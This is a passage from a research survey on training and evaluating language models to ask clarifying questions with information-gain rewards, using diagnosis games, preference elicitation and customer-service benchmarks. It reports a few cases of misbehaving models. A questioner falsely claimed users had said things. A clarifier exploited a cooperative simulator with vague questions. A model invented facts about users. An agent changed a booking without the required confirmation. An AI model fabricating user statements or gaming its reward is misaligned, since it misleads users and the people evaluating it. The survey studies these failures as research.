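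Whether the extra terms are useful depends on whether some questions help in choosing later ones. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for choosing which measurements to pay for in each case, such as which medical tests to order for a patient. It introduces a test called Cube-NM, in which one measurement does help in choosing others. Most of the measurements are divided into several blocks, only one of which is informative in each case. A separate measurement, the context, shows which block that is but nothing about the answer. Schütz and colleagues also warn that rewarding a method during training for the information gained at each step can lead it to make myopic choices.

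The advantage of looking ahead grows with the number of blocks. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that, in a version without noise, the cost of myopic selection grows in proportion to the number of contexts, while the cost with lookahead stays constant for two or more contexts.

Kriz and colleagues turned Cube-NM into a text game with 32 diseases and 25 tests, all equally costly. Twenty-four of the tests form three blocks of eight, one for each of three equally likely contexts, and the last test reveals the context. A test can come back positive, negative or inconclusive. The context is independent of the disease, so the context test has an EIG of exactly zero, like the request for the secret shift in the eight-object game with the coded number.

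A simplified version shows why two steps are enough to change the choice. Suppose each test in the right block is positive for a third of the diseases, negative for another third and inconclusive for the rest, while tests in the wrong blocks are always inconclusive. Without knowing the context, a disease test gains only 0.37 bits, because two times in three it belongs to a wrong block. Once the context is known, a test gains 1.58 bits. With γ = 0.9, the value used in this experiment, starting with the context test earns 0 + 0.9 × 1.58 = 1.43 bits over two steps. Starting with a disease test earns about 1.05 bits, even with the best possible follow-up. Under a one-step reward, the disease test would be chosen because it earns 0.37 bits and the context test earns 0.

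Kriz and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which chose tests without reasoning. It did not know at first which test revealed the context. As expected, it almost always started with the context test after training with the two-step reward, and preferred a disease test after training with the one-step reward. A separate program then named the most probable disease from the results, so the table measures only the choice of tests. It shows how often the program was right over all 96 combinations of disease and context.

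| Tests taken | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

After one test, the two-step model does no better than a blind guess (1 in 32) because it used that test on the context. By the fifth test, it is far ahead. Each column comes from one training run, but the gap is large and follows from the design of the game. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask a question with no immediate value, but not how often such questions are useful in ordinary conversation.

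### Smaller gains in open questioning

Kriz and colleagues looked for similar situations in the animal game. At 160 positions in games of different lengths, GPT-5 proposed four questions and then played eight continuations after each one. The question with the highest immediate EIG was also the best over several questions only 20–40% of the time at the start of the game, and 60–70% after eight to ten questions. Picking one of the four at random would agree 25% of the time, so early agreement was near chance. Some of the disagreement comes from noise, however, because the longer-run estimates use only eight continuations per question.

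Choosing the first question by its estimated gain over two questions left 25.8 candidates after two turns, compared with 28.0 for the myopic choice. Over three questions, the counts were 18.0 and 20.3. The gaps equal 0.12 and 0.17 bits. Part of each gap may be luck, because the best of four noisy estimates tends to look better than it is.

Training with longer horizons helped even less. The researchers compared models trained with K = 1, 2 and 3 and γ = 0.5, all starting from the same 180 positions. Over the next three questions, the K = 2 model gained 0.0116 nats more per question than the myopic (K = 1) model, or about 0.05 bits in total. The K = 3 model gained 0.0080 nats more per question than the myopic model. On the first question alone, the K = 2 model gained slightly less, as expected of a model that gives up a little information now for more later.

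The models were also tested on using what they had learned to predict other facts about a hidden object. After five questions, the K = 3 model answered 32.7% of these correctly, the K = 2 model 30.8% and the myopic model 29.7%. After 20 questions, all three were within one percentage point of each other, with the myopic model highest at 43.8%. The one-step reward therefore does nearly as well in guessing games. The animal game allows a very wide range of questions, and usually one of them immediately splits the remaining candidates fairly well, whereas Cube-NM has no such question until the context is clear.

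### MediQ with exactly five questions

For the transfer to medicine, Kriz and colleagues trained a new copy of Gemma on guessing games about diseases, rather than using the model trained on animals. They took separate lists of 50 diseases for dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology from the answer options in the MediQ benchmark. They then tested the new model on two groups of MediQ cases: 95 dermatology cases whose correct diagnosis was not on the training list, and 92 cases from other specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology.

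The model received the first facts about the patient and the four possible diagnoses, and asked five questions. One copy of GPT-5 played the patient, answering from the record. Another copy read the conversation and estimated the probability of each diagnosis. The Brier score in the table measures the error of these probabilities, so lower is better. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Cases | Measure | Untrained | AR-BED |
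|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology (95) | Accuracy | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 |
| | Probability of the right diagnosis | 76.0% ± 2.2 | 79.2% ± 1.9 |
| | Brier score | 0.165 ± 0.031 | 0.120 ± 0.026 |
| Other specialties (92) | Accuracy | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 |
| | Probability of the right diagnosis | 72.8% ± 2.8 | 78.1% ± 2.4 |
| | Brier score | 0.227 ± 0.042 | 0.157 ± 0.035 |

The accuracy gains amount to four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five in the other specialties. If the two models' results are treated as independent, each gain is about 1.1 times its standard error, and the combined gain is about 1.6 times its standard error. A case-by-case comparison would be more sensitive because both models saw the same patients. All six measures improved, but they describe the same conversations, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence. A modest real improvement is more likely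 than none, but the data don't rule out chance.

The high baseline accuracy also limits how much improvement the test can show. With the untrained model's questions, GPT-5 misdiagnosed only nine of the 95 dermatology patients, so better questions could have corrected at most nine cases. A weaker diagnostic model's accuracy would probably depend more on the quality of the questions.

Under its instructions, the model had to ask one question on every turn, even if it already believed it knew the diagnosis, and could never give a diagnosis itself. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model can tell when a question is needed. ASIG's test on the same benchmark let the doctor stop early, but the larger model did not get better at judging when to do so. Training with AR-BED's reward could hardly have taught this skill, since every attempt had to contain a question, EIG is never negative,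 and the reward did not account for the patient's time.

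## Learning what a person prefers: OPEN and STaR-GATE

Researchers can list the possible right answers in a guessing game or a medical case, but a person's possible preferences are harder to list. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give the example of two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient with no medical background wants simple advice, and neither mentions this in the request. Replies can differ in tone, length, rigour and many other respects, and even fifteen yes-or-no preferences would give 32,768 different profiles.

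People also describe their own taste unreliably. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) studied 1,396 people who first rated how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People's written comments reflected their scoring better than their ratings of the seven qualities did. For example, those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores.

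People sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it. A person who wants essays ranked by "originality" may mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure, and may not know which until they see some essays ranked. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Me Clarify* that a clarifying question in such a case doesn't recover a meaning already fixed in the person's mind, and that too much guidance can steer people towards the system's own suggestions. This is a problem for EIG, which treats the unknown preference as fixed throughout the questioning. If a question leads someone to form a preference, EIG still counts the answer as information about a preference they already had.

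### How OPEN chooses a comparison

The simplest way to learn about a person's preferences is to tell a language model to ask about them. *GATE*, the method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), does this with open questions or with invented examples for the user to accept or reject. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added an explicit calculation of how much each question is expected to reveal. Its method, OPEN, replaces the list of possible answers with weights, one for each feature that might matter to the person.

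In their experiment, the aim was to learn which news articles someone would want to read. GPT-4 first names ten features of articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then draws a large sample of imaginary readers, which the researchers call personas. Each persona has a weight for every feature, positive or negative, and the weights vary more for the features GPT-4 ranked higher. A persona prefers article a to article b with probability

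p(a over b) = σ( θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b) )

where φ(a) marks which features the article has, θ·φ(a) adds up the persona's weights for those features, and σ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. A persona that gives both articles the same total chooses at random.

Each question asks the reader to choose between two options, each with two of the ten features. The 45 possible pairs of features give 990 possible comparisons. OPEN computes the EIG of the comparisons from the personas' answer probabilities and asks the one with the highest EIG.

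Suppose half the personas score the first option two points above the second, and the other half score it two points below. The two groups choose the first option with probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the question has an EIG of 0.47 bits. If the differences were only half a point, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and the EIG would be 0.04 bits. Both comparisons split the personas evenly, but answers to the second would depend mostly on chance because the preferences are weak. OPEN therefore looks for comparisons on which plausible readers strongly disagree.

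GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option. After the answer, OPEN gives more weight to the personas that were likely to answer that way, fits a normal distribution to them, draws a new set from it and repeats the process. To predict a choice between two real articles, OPEN uses GPT-4 to identify each article's features and then applies the personas' average preference. Like BED-LLM, OPEN does all this during the conversation and trains no language model.

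### OPEN's test with people

Handa and colleagues recruited 255 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and assigned them to six combinations of questioner and predictor, with 39 to 48 people in each. Participants answered questions about their interests for five minutes, then made 15 choices between pairs of *New York Times* articles, based on the headlines and opening lines. The score was the rise in prediction accuracy since the start of the conversation, added up over time, so methods that learned faster scored higher.

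OPEN performed best, and the combinations of OPEN and GPT-4 help to show why. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, OPEN's predictor matched people's choices better than GPT-4 did. With OPEN as the predictor, OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 made up. The results were much worse when participants saw the bare list of features instead of a question in plain words, and one wrote of being "thoroughly confused". The language model was therefore useful for wording the questions, and the explicit calculation was better at choosing them and using the answers.

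When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its open questions did far better than any comparisons, including OPEN's. OPEN still had the best overall score, but only because its predictor was much better, and that predictor can't use free-text answers. In a free-text answer, a person can mention something that none of the ten features covers. Handa and colleagues say OPEN's limitations include its fixed features, its restriction to comparisons, and having been tested only on news articles.

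The groups were also small. With only 15 test choices per person, average accuracy over 40 people has a random error of about two percentage points, not counting differences between people. The study is good evidence that an explicit model of preferences can help, but weak evidence of how much.

Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, and their rankings predicted their own choices poorly. Those who answered GPT-4's comparisons thought the questions had covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage much lower after choosing among the real articles. In this study, how well understood people felt would have been a misleading measure of an assistant's questions.

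### Predicting answers instead of naming features

OPEN depends on GPT-4 naming the right features at the start. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) does not use features. It treats knowing a person as being able to predict their answers to other questions, so the EIG of a question is the expected reduction in uncertainty about those answers.

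The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on many people's past answers to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones. To score a question, the program simulates possible replies with this model and calculates how much each reply would reduce the model's uncertainty about the answers it has to predict. Only this model is trained, and the program uses the scores to choose the next question from an existing list.

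One test used survey respondents' answers to 1,498 political questions, another used students' answers to 938 maths questions from a tutoring website, and the third was a version of twenty questions with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each trial, the program could choose among 20 questions to ask and had to predict the answers to five others. Across 10,000 trials per dataset, it predicted those answers better than two simpler methods that did not choose questions by information gain.

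Choosing questions this way helped most with people who gave unusual answers. On target answers that fewer than 30% of people gave, the percentage gain in accuracy over random questions was more than ten times as large as on all targets for the maths and guessing data, and five times as large for the political survey. This makes sense, because a good guess about the average person already predicts common answers. Planning several questions ahead improved results further in all three datasets.

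Choosing questions by EIG can lower accuracy when the model's probabilities are bad. In the same study's guessing game, the original Llama model, before fine-tuning on past answers, had almost 15% lower accuracy on the rare answers when questions were chosen by EIG than when they were picked at random.

Because the people had already answered every question, the program only chose which answers to reveal. This avoids simulating survey respondents, but it leaves out tiredness, misunderstanding and the effect of one question on the answer to the next. The training also shuffled each person's answers, on the assumption that their order doesn't matter.

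### STaR-GATE's training conversations

OPEN and the method of Wang, Zollo and colleagues both calculate, during use, which question to ask. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead learns to ask questions through training. The method combines GATE with STaR, an earlier method in which a model trains repeatedly on its own successful attempts.

STaR-GATE's training uses three models. Mistral-7B is the questioner. Mixtral-8x7B plays the user, following a written profile that the questioner can't see. GPT-4 sees both the profile and the request, and writes the ideal reply for that person. One profile describes Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4's reply assumes that the interview will be online and advises her to check her internet connection.

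GPT-4 also wrote the 110 profiles. The 550 requests came from an existing dataset of everyday questions, such as which wine goes with steak. STaR-GATE split 100 profiles and 500 requests into two halves and paired every profile with every request in the same half, which gave 25,000 combinations. The other ten profiles and 50 requests were kept for testing and gave another 500.

For each training combination of request and profile, the questioner holds ten conversations with the simulated user, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers use a frozen copy of the original Mistral model to compute how probable the ideal reply is after each conversation. They add the conversation that makes it most probable to the training set, then fine-tune the original model to ask the questions in that set. They exclude the simulated user's answers from the training loss so that the model doesn't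 learn to imitate them. The new questioner then holds conversations about the other half of the requests and profiles, and the cycle continues for three rounds.

A model trained only to ask questions may stop answering them. To prevent this, the researchers penalize the model when its replies move away from those of the previous version. In practice, they have the previous version answer the request after each selected conversation and include that reply in the training data.

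Without this safeguard, the trained model won a smaller share of comparisons against the original with each round, because it forgot how to reply. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies instead didn't work either. Those replies used details from the profile that had never come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make up facts about the user. Its win rate fell at first and then settled at 50%, no better than the original.

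### STaR-GATE's score and realized information gain

Write t for the request, s for the conversation, g for the ideal reply and p₀ for the probabilities of the frozen model. The realized information gain of the conversation is

gain(s) = log p₀(g | t, s) − log p₀(g | t)

STaR-GATE uses only the first term. The second term, the probability of the ideal reply before any questions, is the same for all ten conversations, so the conversation with the highest first term also has the highest gain. STaR-GATE therefore picks conversations by realized gain, much as IGPO rewards a search by how much it raises the probability of the right answer. The scoring model is frozen, so its scores can't drift during training as they can in ΔBelief-RL.

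The unknown in this score is the ideal reply rather than the person. A question about June's cat gets no reward unless the answer would change the ideal reply. This makes the score more practical than EIG over profiles, which would reward any question whose answer distinguished June from other people.

Using the best of ten conversations again rewards luck, because realized gain matches EIG only on average. With June, a lucky guess such as "Do you run a restaurant?" could score higher than a broader question that would help with most people, and training would then make the model more likely to try that guess with everyone. The score also covers the whole conversation, so a wasted question stays in the training set if the others were good.

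Some of the rise in the score had little to do with the individual user. Andukuri and colleagues also measured the probability of one person's ideal reply after a conversation with somebody else. It was much lower than after that person's own conversation, but it also rose during training. They attribute this rise to overlap between the profiles, since a bistro owner and a semi-retired criminal profiler who cooks may share some interests. The conversation may also have made longer, more personal replies more probable regardless of the user's answers.

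Conversations ended after a random number of questions, and the score had no penalty for taking up the user's time. The model therefore had no chance to learn when it knew enough, or whether a request needed a question at all.

### How much of the 72% came from better questions

In the test, the original and trained models each held a conversation and replied to the request, and GPT-4 chose the reply that suited the profile better. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The figure was lower when other models simulated the user, at 65% with Mistral-7B and at most 62% with Gemma-7B. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these models may be worse at simulating users, and recommend training with several simulated users.

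Another test separated the effect of the questions from that of the replies by having the original model write both replies, one after its own conversation and one after the trained model's. The reply written after the trained model's conversation won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. If this is a fair measure of the questions, they account for only about a third of the trained model's margin above 50%. The researchers instead suggest that the original model had never learned to use what a conversation revealed. Either way, better questions didn't help much until the model had also learned to use the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found something similar when they removed the checks from BED-LLM's list of hypotheses.

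The test is also circular, because GPT-4 wrote the profiles and the ideal replies and then judged the results. A question counted as good if it brought out what GPT-4 considered relevant. A real astrophysicist might find it strange if an answer about interviews kept mentioning her profession. GPT-4 isn't essential to the method, though. When Llama-3-8B played all the training roles, including writing the ideal replies, the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote them.

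### Later training methods

Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, object that STaR-GATE learns only from good conversations. Their method keeps the best and worst of ten conversations, ranked by the same score, and trains on the pair with DPO, weighting the questions and the final reply separately. To offset the judge's bias toward whichever reply comes first, they average its judgements over both orders. They report a 9.32% improvement on standard preference tasks, again with a simulated user and GPT-4 as the judge.

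*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to make training questions from a user's profile. The method removes parts of a finished profile, then trains the questioner on incomplete profiles paired with questions whose answers would fill the gaps. The simulated user says "I don't know" when the profile doesn't contain the answer, which at least stops it from inventing a preference.

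Bose and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether to train a model to ask questions or to calculate which questions to ask. Their method, CAPE, resembles OPEN but uses complete profiles of other users to learn which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also like worked examples. One answer therefore changes CAPE's estimates of many preferences, including ones it never asks about. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models in the comparison have 8 billion.

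Every method could ask five questions, each about one of 15 qualities of a reply. Simulated users typically cared about two to four of these qualities. GPT-4.1 then wrote the reply from the predicted profile. In the table, 0 is the score for a reply written with no information about preferences, and 100 is the score for one written from the complete profile. The result for the average user required no questions.

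| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama trained with GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The trained questioner did worse in three of the four subjects than a baseline that assumes everyone has average taste. It had learned to ask a nearly fixed list of questions. In maths, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their replies. In one medical example, eight users with entirely different preferences got the same first three questions, and each user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases.

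This result doesn't show that training on information gain fails, because the GRPO reward depended only on the final reply and gave no separate credit to whichever of the model's five questions had helped. Bose and colleagues argue theoretically that the number of training conversations needed under such a reward grows exponentially with the number of questions. The comparison leaves out IGPO, ASIG and AR-BED, which were designed to score each step. Training on guessing games with ΔBelief-RL, which also scores each question, did improve performance on a personalisation test.

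CAPE's lead comes mostly from knowing which preferences go together. On average over the four subjects, it scored only about five points higher than using the average user's preferences. After five questions, choosing adaptively had closed 24% of the remaining gap to the complete profile, compared with 21% for choosing at random. Choosing the questions well saved about one question per user.

OPEN's division of work has therefore held up, with a small, explicit model of preferences still beating a large language model at choosing questions and using the answers. The evidence for STaR-GATE is harder to apply to newer systems, because its 72% is a win rate against an untrained model from 2023, and later methods changed its training without testing it on people. The problem it addressed remains. Bose and colleagues cite tests on the PrefDisco benchmark in which leading models, told to ask about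 preferences, gave a reply that suited the user worse than a generic one in 29% of attempts.

### Real people and simulated ones

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that researchers train with simulated users before testing with people because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of conversations. This leaves open whether questions that are informative about a simulated user's written profile are also informative about a real person.

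Simulated users are easier to learn about than real ones because they volunteer more information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in customer service conversations, one simulator included 4.8 identifying details per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. A simulated customer may give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real one may ask for help with a return and give only a first name. When users volunteer this much, a vague question can score as well as a precise one, so training does little to favor precise questions.

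A cooperative simulated user can also corrupt the training. When Bose and colleagues paired the GRPO questioner with a simulated user that elaborated on every answer, the questioner falsely claimed that the user had said things earlier in the conversation, and the simulated user agreed. The results in the table come from simulated users that answer briefly and volunteer nothing, which the researchers consider closer to how people treat an assistant. They note that their test doesn't cover the noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences of real people.

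*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated participants edited texts more than people did. The extra edits made their preferences easier to infer, so the simulation overstated how well the methods would work.

Simulated users can also distort how preferences are spread over a population. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compares simulated and real choices in 78 design tasks. On a scale where 1 means that all options are equally popular, real choices averaged 0.86 and simulated ones 0.93. People more often had a clear favourite. An EIG calculated from the simulated choices could therefore be too high for questions on which most people agree. In a few tasks the simulated users were unanimous while people were divided, so the EIG would be too low for a useful question.

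Wang, Zollo and colleagues put a limit on the damage. They take the questions that work best in the simulation and prove that

score with real people ≥ score in the simulation − √(A × χ²)

Here the score is the average log probability that the model gives to the answers it has to predict, A is the average of the squared score in the simulation, and χ² measures how much real answers differ from simulated ones. If they don't differ, the questions work as well with people as in the simulation. The more they differ, the less a good result in simulation guarantees a good result with people.

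One response is to build more realistic simulated users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when a judge model can't tell its replies from those of the real user it imitates. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulators trained on human conversations, and points out that chat logs record what people say but rarely why they say it. This gap matters most for preferences, because a simulator may write exactly like a user but give answers that don't match what the user prefers.

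It is also unclear how much people's individual preferences differ. Chen and Zheng tried to predict which responses people would choose in conversations that the model hadn't seen. Information about the individual improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. They found stable differences between people, especially in preferred length, but the estimates were poor with a median of six conversations per person. Well-chosen questions might measure such differences faster than ratings do. But a simulated user with a detailed profile and a GPT-4 reply written to fit it probably has stronger and clearer preferences than most people have when making everyday requests.

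The evidence from people is therefore mostly about methods that calculate which question to ask. OPEN's 255 participants talked to the system and then made real choices, while the work of Wang, Zollo and colleagues used existing answers from real survey respondents and students. STaR-GATE, TO-GATE and CAPE all rely on simulated users. The design of *PRISM-X* (2026) could partly fill this gap. It runs each experiment once with people and once with simulated users built from the same people's profiles. In one version, the simulated users only rank the conversations that their human counterparts had, and in the other they hold their own. Researchers could test a trained questioner the same way, ideally also checking whether being asked questions changes what people want or how carefully they read the reply.

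## Filling in an underspecified task: tool use, software and writing requests

A missing detail can make a task fail, while a wrong guess about someone's taste makes a reply less suitable. A customer who wants to exchange sneakers has to say which size they want and how they will pay. A programmer who reports a bug without the error message leaves someone else to guess what went wrong. A program can check the results of many of these tasks, for example by running tests on code, so researchers can measure whether a question helped.

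Researchers usually train models on underspecified tasks by taking a complete request, hiding part of it and rewarding questions that recover the hidden part. Active Task Disambiguation needs no complete request because it uses questions that split sample solutions. Starting from a complete request is simpler, but the reward then depends on what the request contains and how readily the simulated user reveals it.

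### A clarifier for a customer service agent

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline, who start with a vague request and reveal details gradually. The researchers left the agent unchanged and added a smaller model, the clarifier. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output and either answers "NO" or writes one question for the customer. Its instructions forbid questions about data the agent can look up.

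The clarifier was Qwen3-1.7B, and its training used 2,676 positions from retail conversations. For each position it writes eight outputs, and a simulated customer answers any questions. The training method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the reward is

R = (1/L) × [ log p(G | x, Q, A) − log p(G | x) ]

where G is the customer's true goal written as text, x the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and L the number of word fragments in G. This is realized information gain, and it closely resembles IGPO's reward, with the customer's goal in place of the right answer to a search. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is zero.

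τ-Bench supplies the goal, because each simulated customer follows hidden instructions. Another language model first rewrites these instructions, removing personality traits such as "shy" and turning database notation into sentences.

In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. One candidate question was whether she still wanted the gray leather pair. She said yes, the average log probability of the goal fell from −3.26 to −3.32, and the question's reward was −0.05. Another was how she wished to pay. Her answer included the gift card number, the average rose to −2.62, and the reward was 0.65, so the fragments of the goal became almost twice as probable on average. Some of that rise may have come from the old shoes' color, material and size, which are also part of the goal and which she repeated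 in this answer but not in her answer to the first question.

The redundant question scored below zero, so not asking it would have been better. Unlike EIG, this reward can be negative, so it can discourage the clarifier from asking.

The model being trained also supplies the probabilities, so its scores can drift, as they can with ΔBelief-RL. Deng and colleagues used a stop-gradient and found that the probability of the goal before the question stayed roughly level during training, while the probability after the answer rose. They interpret this as a sign that the questions improved, although drift could produce the same pattern.

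### Why the simulated customer had to be strict

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench's ordinary simulated customer, which is cooperative. The customer would reveal the next part of its goal when asked if it had anything to add. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking such vague questions. It earned high rewards but got stuck in unnatural loops and did poorly when a task needed one precise detail.

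The vague question's score was correct under EIG, because a customer who tells everything gives a different answer for every possible goal. If the answerer in the eight-object game responded to "Anything else?" by naming the object, that question would gain 3 bits, three times as much as the best yes-or-no question. But the score assumes a customer who tells everything, and almost no customers do.

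The researchers therefore wrote a stricter simulated customer for training, played by Qwen3-14B. It answers specific questions but replies to vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." A vague question now gets the same reply whatever the customer's goal, so it reveals almost nothing about that goal. The strict customer also replies "Who are you talking to?" if the clarifier copies the placeholder text from its instructions.

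The tests used the ordinary cooperative simulated customer, so the results don't show how well the clarifier would work with people who volunteer little. Real customers probably fall somewhere between the two simulations, since they give fewer details per turn than simulated ones but do sometimes respond to "Anything else?"

### Results on retail and airline tasks

The clarifier trained only on retail conversations. The test covered 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved over three runs, and the average gives both domains equal weight.

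| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Clarifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained without the prior term | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| None, full goal stated at the start | 20.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 0 |

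The rise from 15.4% to 17.8% amounts to two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks, which could be chance. The drop in questions is much clearer. The trained clarifier asked less than a third as often as the untrained one and solved at least as many tasks.

The last row shows why the success rate could hardly rise further. Even when the customer stated the whole goal at the start, the agent solved only 18% of tasks, so most failures had causes other than missing information. On airline tasks, the agent scored 1.3 points higher with the trained clarifier than with the full goal. Deng and colleagues suggest that learning the details one at a time spares the agent from information overload, but 1.3 points across 50 tasks is less than one task. When they limited the number of questions per task, success rose above 21% at intermediate limits, also higher than with the full goal. Either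 gradual answers do help, or figures from 165 tasks vary by several points.

The judge in the third row was a language model that ranked candidate questions by quality and relevance without seeing the answers, so it could favor a question whose answer gave the agent nothing it needed. The clarifier trained on the judge's scores did as well as the best clarifier on retail tasks but much worse on airline tasks.

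The result without the prior term, where the reward was only the log probability of the goal after the answer, is harder to understand. Deng and colleagues conclude that this reward isn't enough to encourage informative questions. But all eight candidates for a position share the same prior, so, as in STaR-GATE, subtracting it can't change which question scores highest, though it could change how questions compare with silence. If silence still scored zero, every question would score below it, because log probabilities are negative, and the clarifier should have stopped asking. Instead, it asked 2.4 times per task. The five-point gap may therefore come more from variation between training runs than from the missing term.

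Deng and colleagues also paired the same clarifier with four other agents, without further training.

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

The reported average gain is 3.7 points, although the individual rows average 3.4. Success rose for every agent in both domains, which is better evidence than any single row. The gain was 1.4 points on retail tasks, or one to three more tasks completed per agent, and 5.4 points on airline tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the larger untrained clarifier did just as well as the trained one, but it asked 2.7 questions per task compared with the trained one's 0.7.

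Because the clarifier acts only after a tool call, its question can come too late. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it was unclear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total cost. The clarifier asked only after the agent had upgraded the booking. The price was within the budget, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that the customer must confirm a change first.

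### When the database has the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested Deng and colleagues' clarifier in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*. On τ-Bench, it raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 22.9%, a larger gain than in the original study. Ask-before-Plan, an earlier method in which the agent clarifies the request before planning, reached 23.6%. On the newer τ³-bench, success rates were 17.0% with no clarifier, 24.3% with the clarifier and 26.2% with Ask-before-Plan. Asking questions helped in both tests, but training on information gain gave no advantage over the earlier method.

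One reason may be that customers often don't have the missing information. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps in τ-Bench conversations and found that in 89.1% of cases the missing information concerned the outside world, such as the state of an order or a company rule. In the other 10.9%, it concerned what the customer wanted. For example, when a customer asks for a later flight, the agent can look up the ticket number, but only the customer can say what "later" means.

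Their method, PROUR, decides where to look before it writes a question. It generates five interpretations of the customer's goal and estimates the probabilities of the agent's next actions under each. The score for uncertainty about the customer's wishes is

H(average of the five action distributions) − average of their entropies

This is the same subtraction as in the second formula for EIG, with the agent's next action in place of the answer. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the score is high and PROUR asks the customer. If they lead to the same action, PROUR doesn't ask, even though the request is ambiguous. It checks the database or the company's rules if the right action is still unclear, and otherwise the agent acts.

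A single 1.7B model writes both the questions to the customer and the database checks. Li and colleagues trained it with Deng and colleagues' reward, except that for database checks the target is the next action in a reference solution instead of the customer's goal. PROUR solved 28.2% of τ-Bench tasks, compared with 22.5% when an untrained version of the same model wrote the queries and everything else stayed the same. This comparison is the clearest sign in either study that the reward itself helps, though it doesn't separate the two kinds of query. A version of PROUR that could only ask the customer solved 25.2%.

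### Which missing facts matter in a bug report

A customer's goal in τ-Bench fits in a few sentences, while a software bug report can lack many things, some much more important than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured these differences in importance, then built a reward from the measurements.

One study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports from open-source projects with tests that a correct fix must pass. It derived six types of missing information from 112 reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified: error information, implementation details, software versions, steps to reproduce the problem, expected behavior and external references. GPT-5 then rewrote the reports to leave out one to three of these types. Across 700 cases, a coding agent solved 43.8% with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

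To estimate how much each type of information mattered, the researchers trained simple models to predict success from the types present. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the factors behind it. Error information had the highest value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also argue that expected behavior is the type most often missing but not the most useful, but their figures for how often each type is missing conflict. Their list of types has error information missing from 65% of the reports and expected behavior from 33%, while their discussion swaps the two percentages.

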